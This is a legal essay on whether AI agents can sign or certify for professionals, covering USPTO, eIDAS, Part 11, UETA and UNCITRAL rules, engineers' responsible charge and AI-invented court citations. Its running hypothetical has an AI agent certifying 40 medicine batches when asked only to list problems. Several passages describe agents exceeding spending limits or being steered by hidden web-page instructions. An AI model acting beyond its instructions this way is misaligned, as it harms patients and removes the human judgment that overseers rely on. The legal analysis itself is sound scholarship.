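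Signing carries a duty to check. By signing, a lawyer certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry, and the USPTO doesn't count trusting an AI tool's accuracy as one. If she signs a list of earlier inventions that might affect a patent, she certifies that she has reviewed every item on it, whether a person or an AI tool found it. A Qualified Person certifying a batch of medicine has more freedom, because Annex 16 of the EU's good manufacturing practice guide lets her rely on other people's review of the batch records.

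The guidance doesn't have the force of law, but the signature regulations behind it do. The guidance appears to be unchanged, since USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* page still listed it as current in April 2026. The guidance that the office withdrew in November 2025 was a separate document on who counts as an inventor, as USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) explains.

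### 52,000 trademark filings

On 6 August 2025, the USPTO punished the misuse of other people's signatures by terminating more than 52,000 trademark applications and registrations connected to one foreign filing firm (USPTO, 2025). Trademark applicants based abroad must have a US-licensed lawyer. Buchanan's *USPTO Terminates Over 50,000 Trademark Applications and Registrations*, a law firm's summary of the order, reports that the filing firm, a Chinese group known as Seller Growth, got round this by contracting with American lawyers to use their credentials, entering their signatures itself, and sharing accounts. In at least 2,500 applications, it also submitted false evidence that the trademark was in use.

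Some of these lawyers had evidently agreed to let others use their names, but their consent didn't make the filings valid, just as a QP's signed note wouldn't validate a certification that someone else made.

The office could terminate pending applications directly, but registrations it had already granted required an extra step. China IP Law Update's *USPTO Show Cause Order to Cancel More Than 40,000 China-Originated Trademark Registrations* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the office proposed to reopen its decisions on 41,741 trademarks, with application dates going back to 2010. It would cancel each registration and treat the application as pending again, and could then terminate the application. The office argued that the decisions were "tainted at their core" because they rested on false representations. In 2022, Seller Growth had assured customers that they could keep using their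 trademarks as normal.

Mireles (2025), in *Decluttering the US Trademark Register from Fraudulent Filings*, quotes the sanctions against the group itself. The office permanently banned it from filing trademark documents, deactivated its accounts, and blocked the credit cards used to pay the fees.

In January 2026 the USPTO threatened to sanction another Chinese firm over more than 19,000 submissions, some of which used American lawyers' names, credentials and signatures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Threatens to Sanction Chinese Trademark Filing Firm* (2026). USPTO's *Fighting fraud* (2026) reports that by May the office had issued 11 orders in six months, aimed at around 10,500 applications and registrations, for violations that included improper signatures.

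### Why the signature matters to the office

The fullest legal reasoning comes from a much smaller case, which the office made citable as precedent. USPTO's *Final Order for Sanctions* (2025), issued in June, penalised Stelcore, an Indian consulting firm that had entered an American lawyer's signature on clients' applications he hadn't reviewed. Stelcore said it had believed it had his permission. The office held that this made no difference, because nobody may delegate the authority to sign and the firm's intent didn't affect whether it had broken the rules.

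The USPTO considers its signature rules "substantive", not just technical, because of how it examines trademarks. Usually only the applicant takes part, so no opponent can challenge the application's claims and the office has to take much of them on trust. A document's effect also depends on who signed it. If a reply is openly signed by someone who isn't entitled to sign, the office gives it no effect and asks for a properly signed one, and the application lapses if none arrives. A false signature hides the defect, so the office keeps examining an application that should have stopped. The USPTO declared Stelcore's applications "effectively void", though the owners could file new ones with a later date. Bloomberg Law's *Trademark Office Sanctions, Bans India-Based Legal Services Firm* (2025) counted at least 22 Stelcore applications.

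A federal court in North Carolina took a milder view in 2023, calling an improperly entered signature a "technical error" in *Nallapati v. Justh Holdings*. The office disagrees, pointing out that it wasn't a party to the case and that the court distinguished such an error from concerted abuse of the rules. Still, the office can accept a corrected signature if the defect is minor and the party took reasonable care to sign properly.

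A false signature on a patent filing can also leave a court without the person who could explain the document. The USPTO terminated roughly 3,100 patent applications after someone else had entered the signature of one practitioner, Jie Yang, according to an undated USPTO announcement. Yang told investigators that she had known nothing about most of the filings until the office wrote to her in October 2022. In its *Final Order* for one of these applications, the office explained that a court may need to call the signer years later, when someone tries to enforce the patent.

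A void filing can still have consequences for the party behind it. In April 2024, the USPTO issued a *Final Order for Sanctions* against Shenzhen PengCheng Tech concerning a trademark application that named an American lawyer who had neither signed it nor agreed to act. The office treated the proceeding as "effectively void", but added that if PengCheng had authorised someone else to file, it was accountable for the false statements.

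### A borrowed login with no forged signature

According to USPTO's *Final Order* of November 2025, Bentley Olive, a trademark lawyer in North Carolina, broke the account rules, but the office did not find that he broke the signature rules. He was the attorney of record on about 7,035 US trademark applications, and a company in Shenzhen had referred most of his clients. He gave his login to one of the company's employees, and the company used it four times to send clients a link for their own signatures. Olive maintains that he never let anyone else enter his signature.

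The office reprimanded him and put him on probation for 12 months. His account agreement limited the account to his "sole use", and the terms of use made him responsible for everything that happened under the account. He also admitted that he should have examined some of the company's evidence more carefully. He seems to have spent less than five minutes on each application in a group with apparently altered images before submitting it, though he explained that he had reviewed them before logging in. During his probation, he must search the register every two weeks for filings that use his name without his knowledge.

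The order disciplines Olive but doesn't strike out the four documents. In the termination cases, by contrast, the signatures themselves were false, usually as part of a long-running scheme to deceive the office. These cases are good evidence that permission to use a name doesn't make a signature valid, but weaker evidence of how the office would treat an honest lawyer whose AI agent signed one form by mistake. The office could consider how careful she had been and how serious the defect was.

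### An AI agent presses "sign"

In the hard case, as in the 40-batch example, the AI agent signs during a session that the person opened herself, so nobody steals or borrows a password.

Patent office guidance explicitly forbids AI from signing for the named person. Part 1311 doesn't mention AI, but it also forbids this outright, because only the practitioner may complete the authentication that counts as her signature. The requirement that she sign applies no matter who or what signs in her place, so it wouldn't help her to argue that the ban on sharing credentials covers "any other person" and that an AI agent isn't a person.

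Part 11 only implicitly forbids an AI agent from signing with a person's credentials. It restricts a signature to its genuine owner, who might argue that she is using it herself, through an AI agent instead of a mouse. That argument has some force if she has read a record and tells the AI agent to sign it, but none if the AI agent chose what to sign. Even in the first case, each signature needs a component that only she can use, and a password that the AI agent can enter doesn't qualify.

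The position under eIDAS is the least clear. If a manager tells an AI agent to put her name on a particular letter, she has arguably made a simple electronic signature herself, using the agent as a tool. For an advanced or qualified signature, she must have sole control of the key. She plainly has it if she approves each document, and probably doesn't if the agent can use the key without restriction. A standing instruction, such as "sign every invoice under €500 that matches an order", falls between these cases because she chose the rule but hasn't seen the invoices. The Regulation doesn't expressly deal with such instructions. It does provide for company seals, which suggests that automatic approvals belong under the company's name, although the definitions don't require this.

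A document isn't necessarily void if the signer lacked sole control. The signature loses its higher grade and is no longer automatically equivalent to a handwritten one. Whether it is still sufficient depends on the law that required a signature. American contract law is even more permissive about software that clicks "agree", but a contract doesn't usually depend on one particular person's judgment.

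### The 40 signatures

The eIDAS Regulation would probably have little bearing on the 40 batches. It doesn't apply to trust services used only within certain closed systems, and a factory's batch-record system may well be one. In any case, the requirement for a QP's signature comes from the GMP rules.

A remote signing service might still have prevented the accident. If the QP had had to approve every signature on her phone, she would have realized at the first request that something was wrong. But some services let a user approve several documents at once, and it is easy to tap "approve 40 documents" without thinking.

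If the factory also makes medicines for the American market, Part 11 applies to the records it keeps under FDA rules. The AI agent entered no password, so none of its 40 clicks meets the conditions for a signature. Even if the QP's morning login counts as the first signing, each later signing needs a component that only she can use. The draft revision of the EU's Annex 11 would have the same result. An FDA inspector could also reasonably doubt every other approval in the system, including those that people gave themselves.

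The QP who read the files and then told the AI agent to certify the 39 sound batches is in a better position. She knows what she decided, and if the medicine is still in the warehouse, she can sign for it herself in a few minutes. If it has already shipped, the factory has released 39 batches that she approved but the agent signed for. The USPTO could consider how serious the defect was and how much care she took, but Annex 16 contains no such test. The QP and the factory would have to persuade a medicines inspector that her decision was itself the certification, and that the missing signature was only a fault in the record.

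## Whatever is done under a login is the account holder's act

If a QP can disown what an AI agent did in her session, the people who relied on the record bear the consequences of something that only she and her employer could have prevented. The attribution view avoids this by treating everything done under a login as the account holder's own act. This view has good support in contract law but works much less well for certificates.

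Suppose a wholesaler receives an order from a customer's account. The customer's purchasing manager, her assistant, or an AI agent may have placed it, and the wholesaler can't tell which without phoning the manager every time. But the manager can choose the software, limit what it may spend, and log out when she leaves her desk. If she could disown an AI agent's orders, she could keep the ones that turned out well and blame the software for the rest. Holding her to every order prevents this and gives her a reason to be careful.

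### Electronic agents in American law

More than 25 years ago, American legislators dealt with software that makes contracts. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is the model for state law, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011), contains similar rules and lets a state's version of the Uniform Act replace them.

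Both laws define an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to an action without an individual's review. E-SIGN's definition adds that the review must be absent "at the time of the action or response". An electronic agent is not a legal agent. The official comments on the Uniform Act call it "a tool of" the person using it, and give the examples of a bookshop's website that confirms orders and a carmaker's computer that orders parts automatically. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers the definition broad enough to cover modern AI agents.

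Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

Under E-SIGN, a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute doesn't define this phrase, which leaves courts room to decide, as Baker McKenzie points out. Section 9 of the Uniform Act is more specific, attributing an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". According to the comments, a purchase order is attributable to the buyer whether she types her name on it, an employee with authority types it, or her computer, which she has programmed to reorder stock, adds it.

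Under the Act, not everything done under a login is the account holder's act. The wholesaler can prove whose act it was in any way, including by showing how reliable the password or other security procedure was, but the Act creates no presumption that the account holder was at the keyboard. A correct password is evidence, perhaps strong evidence, that she can rebut with evidence of forgery. If a burglar orders a thousand laptops through her account, section 9 doesn't make the order hers.

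An electronic signature also requires intent, since both laws define it as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". According to the comments on the Uniform Act, someone may use a private key "solely as an access device", without intending to sign anything. Logging in to a batch-record system in the morning is normally this kind of access.

### UNCITRAL's 2024 model law

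The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has dealt with AI more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 and published with a guide for legislators the following year (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they haven't, the Model Law attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

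The guide attributes an action to the person with the strongest link to it. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, and what is normal in the trade. An action can be attributed to the user even if she didn't know what the system did or expect the outcome.

UNCITRAL uses "attribution" narrowly, to mean identifying a person behind the system's output so that nobody can treat the system itself as the one who acted. Attribution doesn't establish that the account holder, rather than an impostor, was using the system, or settle who is liable. UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996) comes closer to treating whatever is done under a login as the account holder's act. In some circumstances, it entitles a recipient to treat a message as the apparent sender's even if someone without authority sent it.

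The 2024 text also has an optional exception in Article 8. The other party can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. For example, if a seller's AI agent offered a €40,000 machine for €4, the buyer probably couldn't insist on that price. Under Article 10, a firm that breaks a legal rule doesn't escape the consequences just because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise.

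A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes an effort to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one. Private contracts may create binding rules sooner. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes terms that firms could use, though it is a working draft that the European Law Institute has yet to approve.

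### A lawyer's login as her signature

In American federal courts, a lawyer has signed a filing if it was made through her electronic account, she authorised it, and her name is on the signature block. It doesn't matter who submitted it. This rule is Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 5(d)(3)(C), which CustomsMobile reproduces. The provision took effect on 1 December 2018, according to a note to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Local Rule 5-7*.

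Individual courts have added their own rules. The Northern District of California's *Local Rule 5-1* treats a user ID and password as a lawyer's permanent electronic signature. The lawyer may authorise another person to file with them but "retains full responsibility" for the document. In the Central District of Illinois, *Local Rule 11.4* says that using the login counts as a signature, even for federal Rule 11, which sets out lawyers' duties when they sign.

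The US Patent and Trademark Office does not let anyone else enter a lawyer's signature, but in California's federal courts, a secretary may use the lawyer's login to file a brief that the lawyer has approved. A legal system can evidently choose to treat a login as a signature, at least for some documents.

But the federal rule depends on a human decision, because the lawyer must have authorised the filing. If she approves a brief and tells an AI agent to file it, she seems to meet all three conditions. The local rules are less helpful to her, since California's refers to "another person" and Indiana's to an "authorized agent", and software may be neither. If the AI agent files a draft she hasn't approved, the filing meets the account and name conditions but lacks her authorisation. The Illinois rule doesn't mention authorisation, though a local rule must be consistent with the national one.

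The rule also has a limited scope. E-SIGN excludes briefs, pleadings and other official court documents, so the courts had to make their own arrangements for them, which don't cover decisions about medicines or bridges.

### Tool or legal agent?

Lawyers have two theories of why an AI agent's action should count as its user's. In ordinary purchases they usually give the same answer.

*Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021), a working paper from the National University of Singapore, sets out the instrument theory in full. On this theory, the user acts through an AI agent as she would through any other tool, and the agent doesn't act on her behalf. Seng and Tan borrow an example from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. An owner trains his dog to fetch beer from the local shop and pays for it later. If the dog goes without being told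 to, the owner still owes the shop for the beer. The dog isn't his legal agent, because only a person can be one, and the *Restatement* excludes computers for the same reason.

Courts have long treated what a machine does as the act of its owner. In a 1933 American case, a coin-operated meter sold gas without any human being involved. In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, the owner of a garage made a contract through a ticket machine.

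Seng and Tan think that treating software as a legal agent would add little. If a human legal agent claims authority she doesn't have, an outsider who deals with her can sue her. Software can't promise that it has authority, and suing it would be useless. The user can also be liable for carelessness in choosing, testing or monitoring the software, whether or not it has legal status.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who favour legal agency, object that the instrument theory makes the user liable for every error, including malfunctions. Seng and Tan reply with the example of an eBay auction. The seller, the bidder and eBay each act through their own software. If the bidder enters the wrong maximum price, the mistake is hers. If the bidding software malfunctions, the risk falls on eBay, which developed and runs it.

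This reply requires a clear distinction between a bad instruction and a malfunction, which is harder to make with AI agents. When the QP asked for a list of problems and the AI agent went on to certify, one person could blame her for wording the request too loosely and another could blame a defective product.

The theory also assumes that software stays within limits set by its user, which was roughly true of a computer that reorders car parts. But the user of an AI agent hasn't programmed it. Proskauer suggests that a developer could build a shopping assistant that favours the developer's business partners, in which case the user would be acting through a tool designed to serve someone else's interests. The Uniform Act's 1999 comments address part of this problem. They say that AI might one day let electronic agents act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they leave courts free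 to adapt the definition.

The other theory applies apparent authority, a doctrine of agency law that binds a principal if her own words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that her legal agent had authority. For AI agents, Baker McKenzie expects this to depend on practical matters such as which permissions and credentials a company handed over and how it presented the AI agent to outsiders. Stern and Greenwood add in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a post for Stanford's CodeX centre, that the company running the AI agent could itself be the customer's legal agent, even though the software can't be. The customer may also ratify a purchase by approving it afterwards.

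Apparent authority doesn't fit well when an AI agent uses a person's own login, because the outsider doesn't know that anyone other than the account holder is involved. A court would have to extend the doctrine, perhaps by reasoning that the account holder let the agent's actions pass as her own. The doctrine applies more naturally to on-behalf-of access, where the outsider can see both the account holder's name and the agent's.

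### Whose knowledge counts: Quoine v B2C2

A court sometimes needs to know what a party to a contract was thinking. For example, a contract may fail if one side knew that the other was making a serious mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply this rule to trades between computer programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through software. After a fault cut the exchange off from outside market prices, B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The court held that the trades made through the programs were binding contracts and that Quoine had no right to cancel them. Seng and Tan count the case as support for the instrument theory because the court didn't need agency law to reach this result.

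Quoine argued that B2C2 must have known the price was a mistake. B2C2's staff were not watching the trades, and a program doesn't know anything, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew. The program was deterministic and did exactly what he had written it to do. The majority asked whether, when he wrote it or at any time before the trades, he had known that such a price could result only from the other side's mistake, and whether he had meant to profit from that. He had set the extreme price as a fallback for when the program lacked usable market data, and the majority did not find that he had the necessary knowledge. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone wrong.

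The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent. B2C2's programmer chose the price himself, whereas the QP programmed nothing, and the people who trained the AI model had presumably never heard of her factory. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule under which a system's design and the circumstances of its use could reveal a person's state of mind, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

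### When an AI agent exceeds its instructions

In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the AI agent orders 101 two-packs. In another, a user sets a limit of $100 for running shoes and the agent spends £250. Proskauer expects the user to be responsible to the seller by default, though she may try to recover the money from the agent's developer. Developers will often try to prevent that through their terms of service.

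Under section 10 of the Uniform Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can withdraw if the system gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly, return what she received, and not have benefited from it. This protects a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation page. It doesn't cover errors by the shopper's own AI agent, which fall under the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

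A strict instrument theory makes the user responsible for both the shoes and the dog food, because a tool has no authority to exceed. Apparent authority would also bind the user to the shoe order, since the seller couldn't have known about the $100 limit. It might release the user from the dog food order if that order was so odd that the seller should have checked. UNCITRAL's optional Article 8 would work similarly. These limits seem right, because the reason for binding the user was to protect outsiders who couldn't have known that something was wrong.

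Attribution is harder to settle when a stranger uses hidden instructions in a web page to steer an AI agent into placing an order. If the stranger had stolen the account holder's password and placed the order himself, it wouldn't be her act under section 9. But UNCITRAL's guide counts third-party interference among the causes of unexpected actions, so the steered agent's order could still be attributed to her under Article 7, and she would need Article 8 to escape it. One can defend the difference by arguing that she chose a tool that strangers can steer, but her carelessness may also have helped the password thief.

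### Contracts and certificates

All these rules concern transactions. The Uniform Act defines a transaction as taking place between two or more persons, and the comments exclude acts that a person performs alone, such as making a will. Batch certification may be less clearly excluded, because the Act does cover a firm's internal records if they relate to a sale. But even where the Act applies, it mainly lets people do electronically what they used to do on paper. E-SIGN likewise leaves legal requirements in place, except those that call for writing, signatures or paper.

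The best guide to certificates is the Act's treatment of notaries, who confirm people's identities and witness their signatures. Section 11 lets a notary sign electronically, so a login can replace the rubber stamp. According to the comments, the notary must still be in the room with the person, confirm that person's identity, and swear to it.

The difference is justified because a person can agree to a contract in general terms and in advance, but the QP can't responsibly certify a particular batch before she has the evidence about it. B2C2's programmer could decide which prices to accept long before anyone offered them, and nobody needed to think about each trade.

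A seller who receives an order wants to be paid, and holding the account holder to the contract achieves that. But a patient wants someone competent to have considered whether the tablets are safe. Treating the AI agent's click as the QP's act might give the patient somebody to sue, but it can't supply that judgment.

Apparent authority doesn't help either, since anyone in the trade should know that a QP can't authorise software to certify for her. Ratification also fails, because if she approved the certifications the next morning without assessing the batches, she would only be delegating the decision after the event. If she did assess them, she could certify them herself.

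### The 40 batches under the attribution view

On the attribution view, the QP has certified all 40 batches, because the AI agent acted in her session.

American contract statutes and an unenacted model law are the best available statement of this view. They don't govern release at a European factory, and even they don't clearly attribute the certification to the QP. The AI agent is an electronic agent, so its action must be attributed to somebody. Under UNCITRAL's test, that is whoever used it for the purpose in question, and the QP used it to review records, not to certify. One could reply that an unexpected outcome isn't enough to prevent attribution to her. But the factory let her use the AI agent and profits from selling the medicine, so its link to the action may be at least as strong as hers. Attributing the action to the factory would be enough for a contract, but not for a certificate,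 because only a QP can give one.

She also did not sign the 40 records in the American sense, because she logged in to get access and never intended to sign them. Even if a court attributed the clicks to her, section 9 would leave their effect to other law, in this case the EU's requirement that a QP certify each batch.

Suppose the AI agent had also used the session to accept a wholesaler's order for all 40 batches. The factory would probably be bound to deliver them, as long as the wholesaler had no reason to suspect an error. But the agent's 40 certificates would be invalid, so the factory couldn't lawfully ship any batch until the QP had certified it. On the principle in Article 10, the factory couldn't blame the software for the delay. It would have to get the sound batches certified quickly and replace the one with the unresolved deviation, or pay damages.

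The attribution view is more useful as a rule about proof. If a batch harmed someone, a QP who had certified it carelessly might claim that an AI agent had certified it. An inspector shouldn't have to take her word for it, and could reasonably treat each entry as hers until she produced evidence that it wasn't. The QP in this case has such evidence, since 40 batches were certified in 12 minutes and there is no sign that she opened a file. But if she relied on it, she would also be admitting that she had left her right to certify open to software, and that the factory had no valid certificate for any of the 40 batches.

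## A licensed professional may delegate the work and answer for it

Few engineers or lawyers personally produce everything they sign. On the middle view, other people may do most of the work, and the licensed professional adopts it as her own by directing it closely and then signing it. If she signs without having directed the work, she breaks the rules of her profession. The attribution view, by contrast, would make the work hers because it was done under her login.

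### Responsible charge

American engineers call the necessary degree of direction "responsible charge". Each state licenses its own engineers, but the state licensing boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which publishes model rules. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), quotes the NCEES definition of the term as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work.

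Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2023), an engineer's seal certifies that she did the work herself or that others did it under her responsible charge. She may not seal anything else. If others prepared the document, it must meet four conditions, and there must be documentation for each:

1. The client asked the engineer, or someone in her firm, for the work.
2. She supervised its preparation and had input before its completion.
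3. She reviewed the final version.
4. She had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

The first condition is presumably aimed at people who draw up plans themselves and then look for an engineer to stamp them. The second matters most for AI. According to NSPE, an engineer who only reviews drawings after someone else has prepared them was not in responsible charge. A finished drawing shows how thick a beam is, but it may not show what load the designer assumed or which alternatives he rejected. An engineer who was there when he chose the load can quickly correct it, but one who first sees the drawing at the end may have to reconstruct his reasoning to tell whether anything is wrong.

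The model rules also cover an engineer who takes over someone else's unfinished project. She has to perform all the professional services, including the calculations and building-code research, and the burden is on her to show that she has. The calculations must be her own or come from people she directed. She doesn't have to redo the drafting, so drafting counts as work that anyone can do.

NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), the papers for its August meeting, includes a motion to define a seal as representing that the engineer is "in responsible control of the sealed document". The motion would also define a digital signature as one that the engineer executes or adopts with the intent of verifying or authenticating the document. A signature that an AI agent applied without the engineer's knowledge would not meet that definition.

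### The groundwater engineer

The most detailed professional opinion on AI and responsible charge is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, from NSPE's Board of Ethical Review. It concerns an environmental engineer who had to write a report on a contaminant and to design changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to check the engineer's drafts had retired. The engineer had an AI tool draft the report and produced the plans with AI drafting software that was new to the market and to the engineer.

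The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The ethics board held that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, but criticised the engineer for entering the client's confidential information into the tool and omitting technical citations. It found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. The board compared using AI to directing an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the output, and accept it only after understanding it. AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as a human's.

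The board doesn't seem to apply its definition consistently. The AI tool wrote the report after "a few refining prompts", and most of the engineer's effort came afterwards, which looks a lot like reviewing a document that someone else has prepared. The engineer had observed the site for more than a year and supplied the information for the report, which could count as involvement from the start, but the engineer supplied the information for the plans too. The difference between the two documents was how carefully the engineer checked them. If so, a thorough enough review can make up for some lack of earlier involvement, at least for a report whose facts anyone can look up.

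The opinion is about professional ethics and doesn't bind the state boards. Some of these have begun to write their own guidance.

### North Carolina asks for more than it would of an intern

*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, requires an engineer who uses AI to exercise direct control over the work, oversee all input data, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer should also keep records of the inputs, the outputs and the validation method.

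She must be able to reproduce every result, though she doesn't have to do so, and she could presumably use ordinary engineering software. This is still a demanding standard, since a senior engineer isn't usually expected to know every table that an intern consulted.

AI agents will have particular trouble with the rule on inputs. Suppose an engineer asks one to size a drainage pipe, and it finds local rainfall figures online. Under the guidelines, she should use only data she has verified, and the data should not change without her knowledge. She would have to give the agent the figures herself, or make it stop and show her what it had found before it calculated anything.

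States also differ on who may do the work. A Georgia rule lets an engineer seal only plans prepared by herself or by "an individual in the employ of" the engineer, and she must interact with that individual daily. An AI agent isn't an individual and nobody employs it, so in Georgia it can at most be a tool that the engineer or her staff use. North Carolina had a similar limit until 2024, when its Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors removed the word "employee" from its rule and instead spelled out what control requires. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects' *Direct Supervision of Work* calls for a "continuous process" of examination and direction throughout the work, which would be hard to provide when an AI agent completes a design in four minutes.

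Other boards have so far only given advice. In January 2026 Idaho's board sent its licensees *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, a letter enclosing a 2025 NCEES position statement. The statement says licensed professionals are responsible for decisions that involve AI and tells them to check the AI's output independently. Idaho had not written any of this into law, and the board expected more guidance or regulation in the coming years.

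### Rule 11 and the trusted subordinate

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies a similar idea to lawyers in American federal courts. A lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, she believes it has a proper basis in fact and law. Junior colleagues can write the paper, but she must judge for herself whether it has that basis.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Ray LeFlore represented a man who accused Marvel and others of using his film script without permission. The defendants had documents that gave them the rights, so LeFlore alleged they had forged his client's signatures. The trial judge found too little evidence of forgery and imposed a $100,000 sanction because LeFlore's side had not investigated the claim enough. LeFlore had formed a partnership during the case, and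 the judge divided the sanction between him and the firm.

The Supreme Court decided by eight votes to one that the firm didn't have to pay. Partners are usually liable for each other's authorised acts, but Rule 11 departs from that rule. A lawyer who signs a paper must satisfy himself that it is sound, and he "cannot leave it to some trusted subordinate", or to a partner. By signing, he represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment". Because the duty was his alone, the Court thought only he should be punished.

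Justice Marshall dissented. He saw no conflict between holding the lawyer responsible and holding the firm responsible, and thought that a firm at risk of sanctions would check its lawyers' work more carefully. The rule's drafters later took a similar position, and since 1993 Rule 11 has made a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, except in exceptional circumstances. *Pavelic* is therefore no longer good law on who pays, but the amendment didn't let the signer delegate her judgment.

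In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a client who signs a court paper has the same "personal, nondelegable responsibility" as a lawyer. It did not decide whether a company's representatives could sign as the company.

A batch of medicine can't go on sale without a QP's certification, but a breach of Rule 11 doesn't necessarily invalidate a filing. Under the version in *Pavelic*, the court struck out an unsigned paper unless someone signed it promptly after the omission was discovered. If a lawyer signed without a proper inquiry, the court punished the lawyer, but the paper remained filed. So a lawyer who signs an AI-written brief without reading it has still filed it, and may be punished.

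### Invented cases in New York and London

Most AI-related tests of these duties have involved court filings that cite invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, one lawyer researched a brief with ChatGPT and another signed it without checking it. Several of the cases it cited didn't exist. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm. The signer had relied on his colleague, which *Pavelic* had ruled out 34 years earlier.

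American lawyers also have a duty to supervise. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.3, a lawyer who directly supervises a non-lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct fits the lawyer's own professional obligations. This duty also covers work that never reaches a court, such as a letter to a client, which no one signs under Rule 11.

According to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), a barrister in England relied on five invented cases in a claim for a homeless man, Frederick Ayinde, against the London Borough of Haringey. Ayinde's solicitors called them "cosmetic errors". The judge couldn't determine whether AI had generated the cases. He ordered the legal team to pay wasted costs and referred them to their regulators.

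A more senior court then held in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before relying on them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The court saw this as the same responsibility that lawyers already bear when they use research by a trainee solicitor or pupil barrister.

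The judges also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure everyone understands their duties when using AI, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so. They said public criticism alone would rarely be a sufficient response to fake material. Even so, New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the court decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers before it.

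Within a year, another English court had criticised a firm and its senior lawyers. Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence* describes *Cork v Smith* (2026), in which a junior solicitor researched and wrote a letter to the court with an AI tool that the firm was piloting. The firm submitted two AI-generated letters containing false and misleading information, and the judge publicly admonished the firm, a senior associate and a partner. In *Training officers of the court in the age of AI*, Mason writes that the ruling "sent a shiver down the spines of many law firm leaders", because most earlier cases had involved individuals using AI without much oversight.

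### How much an English solicitor can hand over

In the United States, a nurse may fill in the whole prescription for a controlled drug, but only the doctor may sign it. The English rules on running a court case allow much more delegation. Only authorised people, such as solicitors, may "conduct litigation", and doing so without authorisation is a crime, but law firms have always relied on trainees and paralegals for much of the work.

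In 2025 a High Court judge cast doubt on this practice by holding that an unauthorised person who performs these tasks is conducting litigation, even under supervision. As the Law Gazette explains, this seemed to make paralegals' ordinary work a crime. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in March 2026 in *Julia Mazur and another v Charles Russell Speechlys LLP* (2026). Under the new rule, quoted by Crowther, Williams and Brain (2026) in *Mazur decision*, an unauthorised person may perform any of the tasks on behalf of an authorised person who retains responsibility. The law then treats the authorised person as the one conducting the litigation. Coupland (2026), in *Mazur*, reports that there will be no further appeal.

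The professional's responsibility has to be more than nominal, though. LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026) highlights a warning from Lady Justice Andrews, one of the judges, that there is still an offence if the unauthorised person is really running the case.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) rewrote its guidance, *Effective supervision*, after the ruling. The guidance gives firms a good deal of freedom, but a supervisor must understand the work and be able to exercise "proper direction, management, supervision and control". Supervisors should see work at key stages where appropriate, and need to follow complex matters as they develop. Supervision should always include some direct discussion. Firms should be able to produce evidence of their arrangements and the reasons for them.

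How much a supervising lawyer has to read depends on the risk. For high-risk work, she may need to know something about every file. If the work is standardised and broadly low-risk, a small sample may be enough, but it should include files the junior didn't ask her to look at. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that the SRA could take enforcement action if an unauthorised person in effect takes over a case, for example by deciding its strategy. Firms may use AI to help with supervision, but an authorised individual must remain accountable for the process and the work.

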